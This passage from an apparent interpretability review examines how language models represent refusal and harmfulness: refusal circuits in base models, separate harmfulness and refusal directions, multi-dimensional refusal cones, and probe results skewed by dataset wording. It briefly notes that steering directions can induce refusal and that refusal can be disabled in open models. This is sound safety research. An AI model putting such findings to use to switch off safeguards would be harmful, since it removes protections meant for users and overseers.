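Some refusal also exists before safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful requests. In each model, it also found a circuit of less than 1% of the feed-forward neurons that refused every harmful request when run without the other feed-forward neurons. A circuit that refused all requests would get the same score, so its responses to harmless requests matter too. Base models may also have learned some refusals from instruction data in late pretraining or mid-training, in which case these comparisons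 start from models that have already had a little safety training.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts

Most experiments compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so a difference in activations could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also included harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing markers.

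The exceptions tended to lie near requests of the same harmfulness at the end of the request, but near requests that got the same response at the end of the prompt, only a few tokens away. The model therefore groups the same requests in two ways. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity varies by layer and is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

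Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions have different effects by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mostly produce words associated with refusal, which would make it closer to a property of the output than to a judgement about the request.

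The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain an earlier result about base models. Du and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B had very low similarity to the directions in its post-trained versions. But a base model refuses far fewer harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent harmfulness, while the instruct model's represents refusal. If so, part of the apparent change comes from comparing two different concepts.

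Du and colleagues also added these directions to activations for 100 harmless requests. Adding the base model's direction raised that model's refusal rate from 1% to 59%. With the same direction, a version trained only with SFT refused 85% of the requests, while Meta's instruct model refused 8%. The instruct model refused 100% when its own direction was added. The two post-trained models come from different developers, so the difference between 85% and 8% may not be due to the stages after SFT.

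Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models, so it is unclear when in training the two groupings separate. Several studies have found that refusal can be disabled in open models, in some cases with little change to the representation of harmfulness.

### One direction or many

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one direction to the residual stream made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, revised this picture. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture

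r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension.

A cone of refusal directions can arise even if refusal depends on only one direction in later layers. Suppose that direction is w = (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N, where the bᵢ are the cone's orthonormal basis vectors. A mixture λ₁b₁ + … + λ_Nb_N with nonnegative weights and length 1 has a component of (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√N along w, which is at least 1/√N. In a five-dimensional cone, this minimum is about 0.45. If a component of that size is enough to cause refusal, every direction in the cone causes it.

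Wollschläger and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the cone. They found several directions that each affect refusal but hardly influence one another in any layer. This makes a single refusal mechanism unlikely, although they optimised all the directions for the same target responses. Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying circuits. Their independent searches of the same checkpoint found refusal circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average.

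A cone describes a continuous set of ways to push an activation, so it doesn't show where real activations lie. Activations for real requests could still form two tight clusters or fill the space between answering and refusing. The cone also doesn't show whether refusal responds gradually or suddenly to a push. Wollschläger and colleagues look for directions along which refusal becomes more likely as the push grows, and either response would meet that condition.

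### Clusters that come from the test prompts

Du and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. These datasets differ in style and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), which used benign prompts from the Dolly dataset, probes reached 99 to 100% accuracy on four collections of malicious prompts. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 37% on "cleaned" versions that control for surface patterns. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a probe that transfers better to new datasets, but does not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

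Even with matched wording, the middle may be empty only because the test set contains no intermediate cases, a problem that also affects Reblitz-Richardson's paired sentences. Borderline requests can show whether the gap is real. XSTest contains safe requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble dangerous ones. Weng and colleagues split these requests by whether the model wrongly refused them. On average, the refused requests had higher harmfulness scores than the answered ones but lower scores than the requests in AdvBench. This could mean that individual refused requests lie in the middle, or that some lie in the harmful cluster and the rest in the harmless one. We need the scores of individual requests to tell which.

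A better test would use requests that people have rated from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with the same sensitive words at every level. Researchers could measure where each activation falls on the line between the harmful and harmless averages, as in the occupancy test, using the same inputs before and after safety training. The possible effects of safety training would produce different results.

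| Effect of safety training | Activations at the end of the request | Activations at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a division | Harmful and harmless requests overlap before training and separate afterwards | Separate only after training |
| Widens a division | The averages already differ, but borderline requests leave the middle only after training | The middle also empties |
| Connects a division to refusal | Borderline requests keep their positions | Requests separate by whether the model refuses them, only after training |

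The post-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B would suit this test. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark. The rate fell to 3.0% after SFT for the Instruct version, rose during DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Most of the change in behaviour happened during SFT, so the most informative comparison is between the checkpoints just before and after it. SFT also taught the model to follow instructions in general, so researchers would need a second SFT run without the safety examples to identify the changes caused by safety training.
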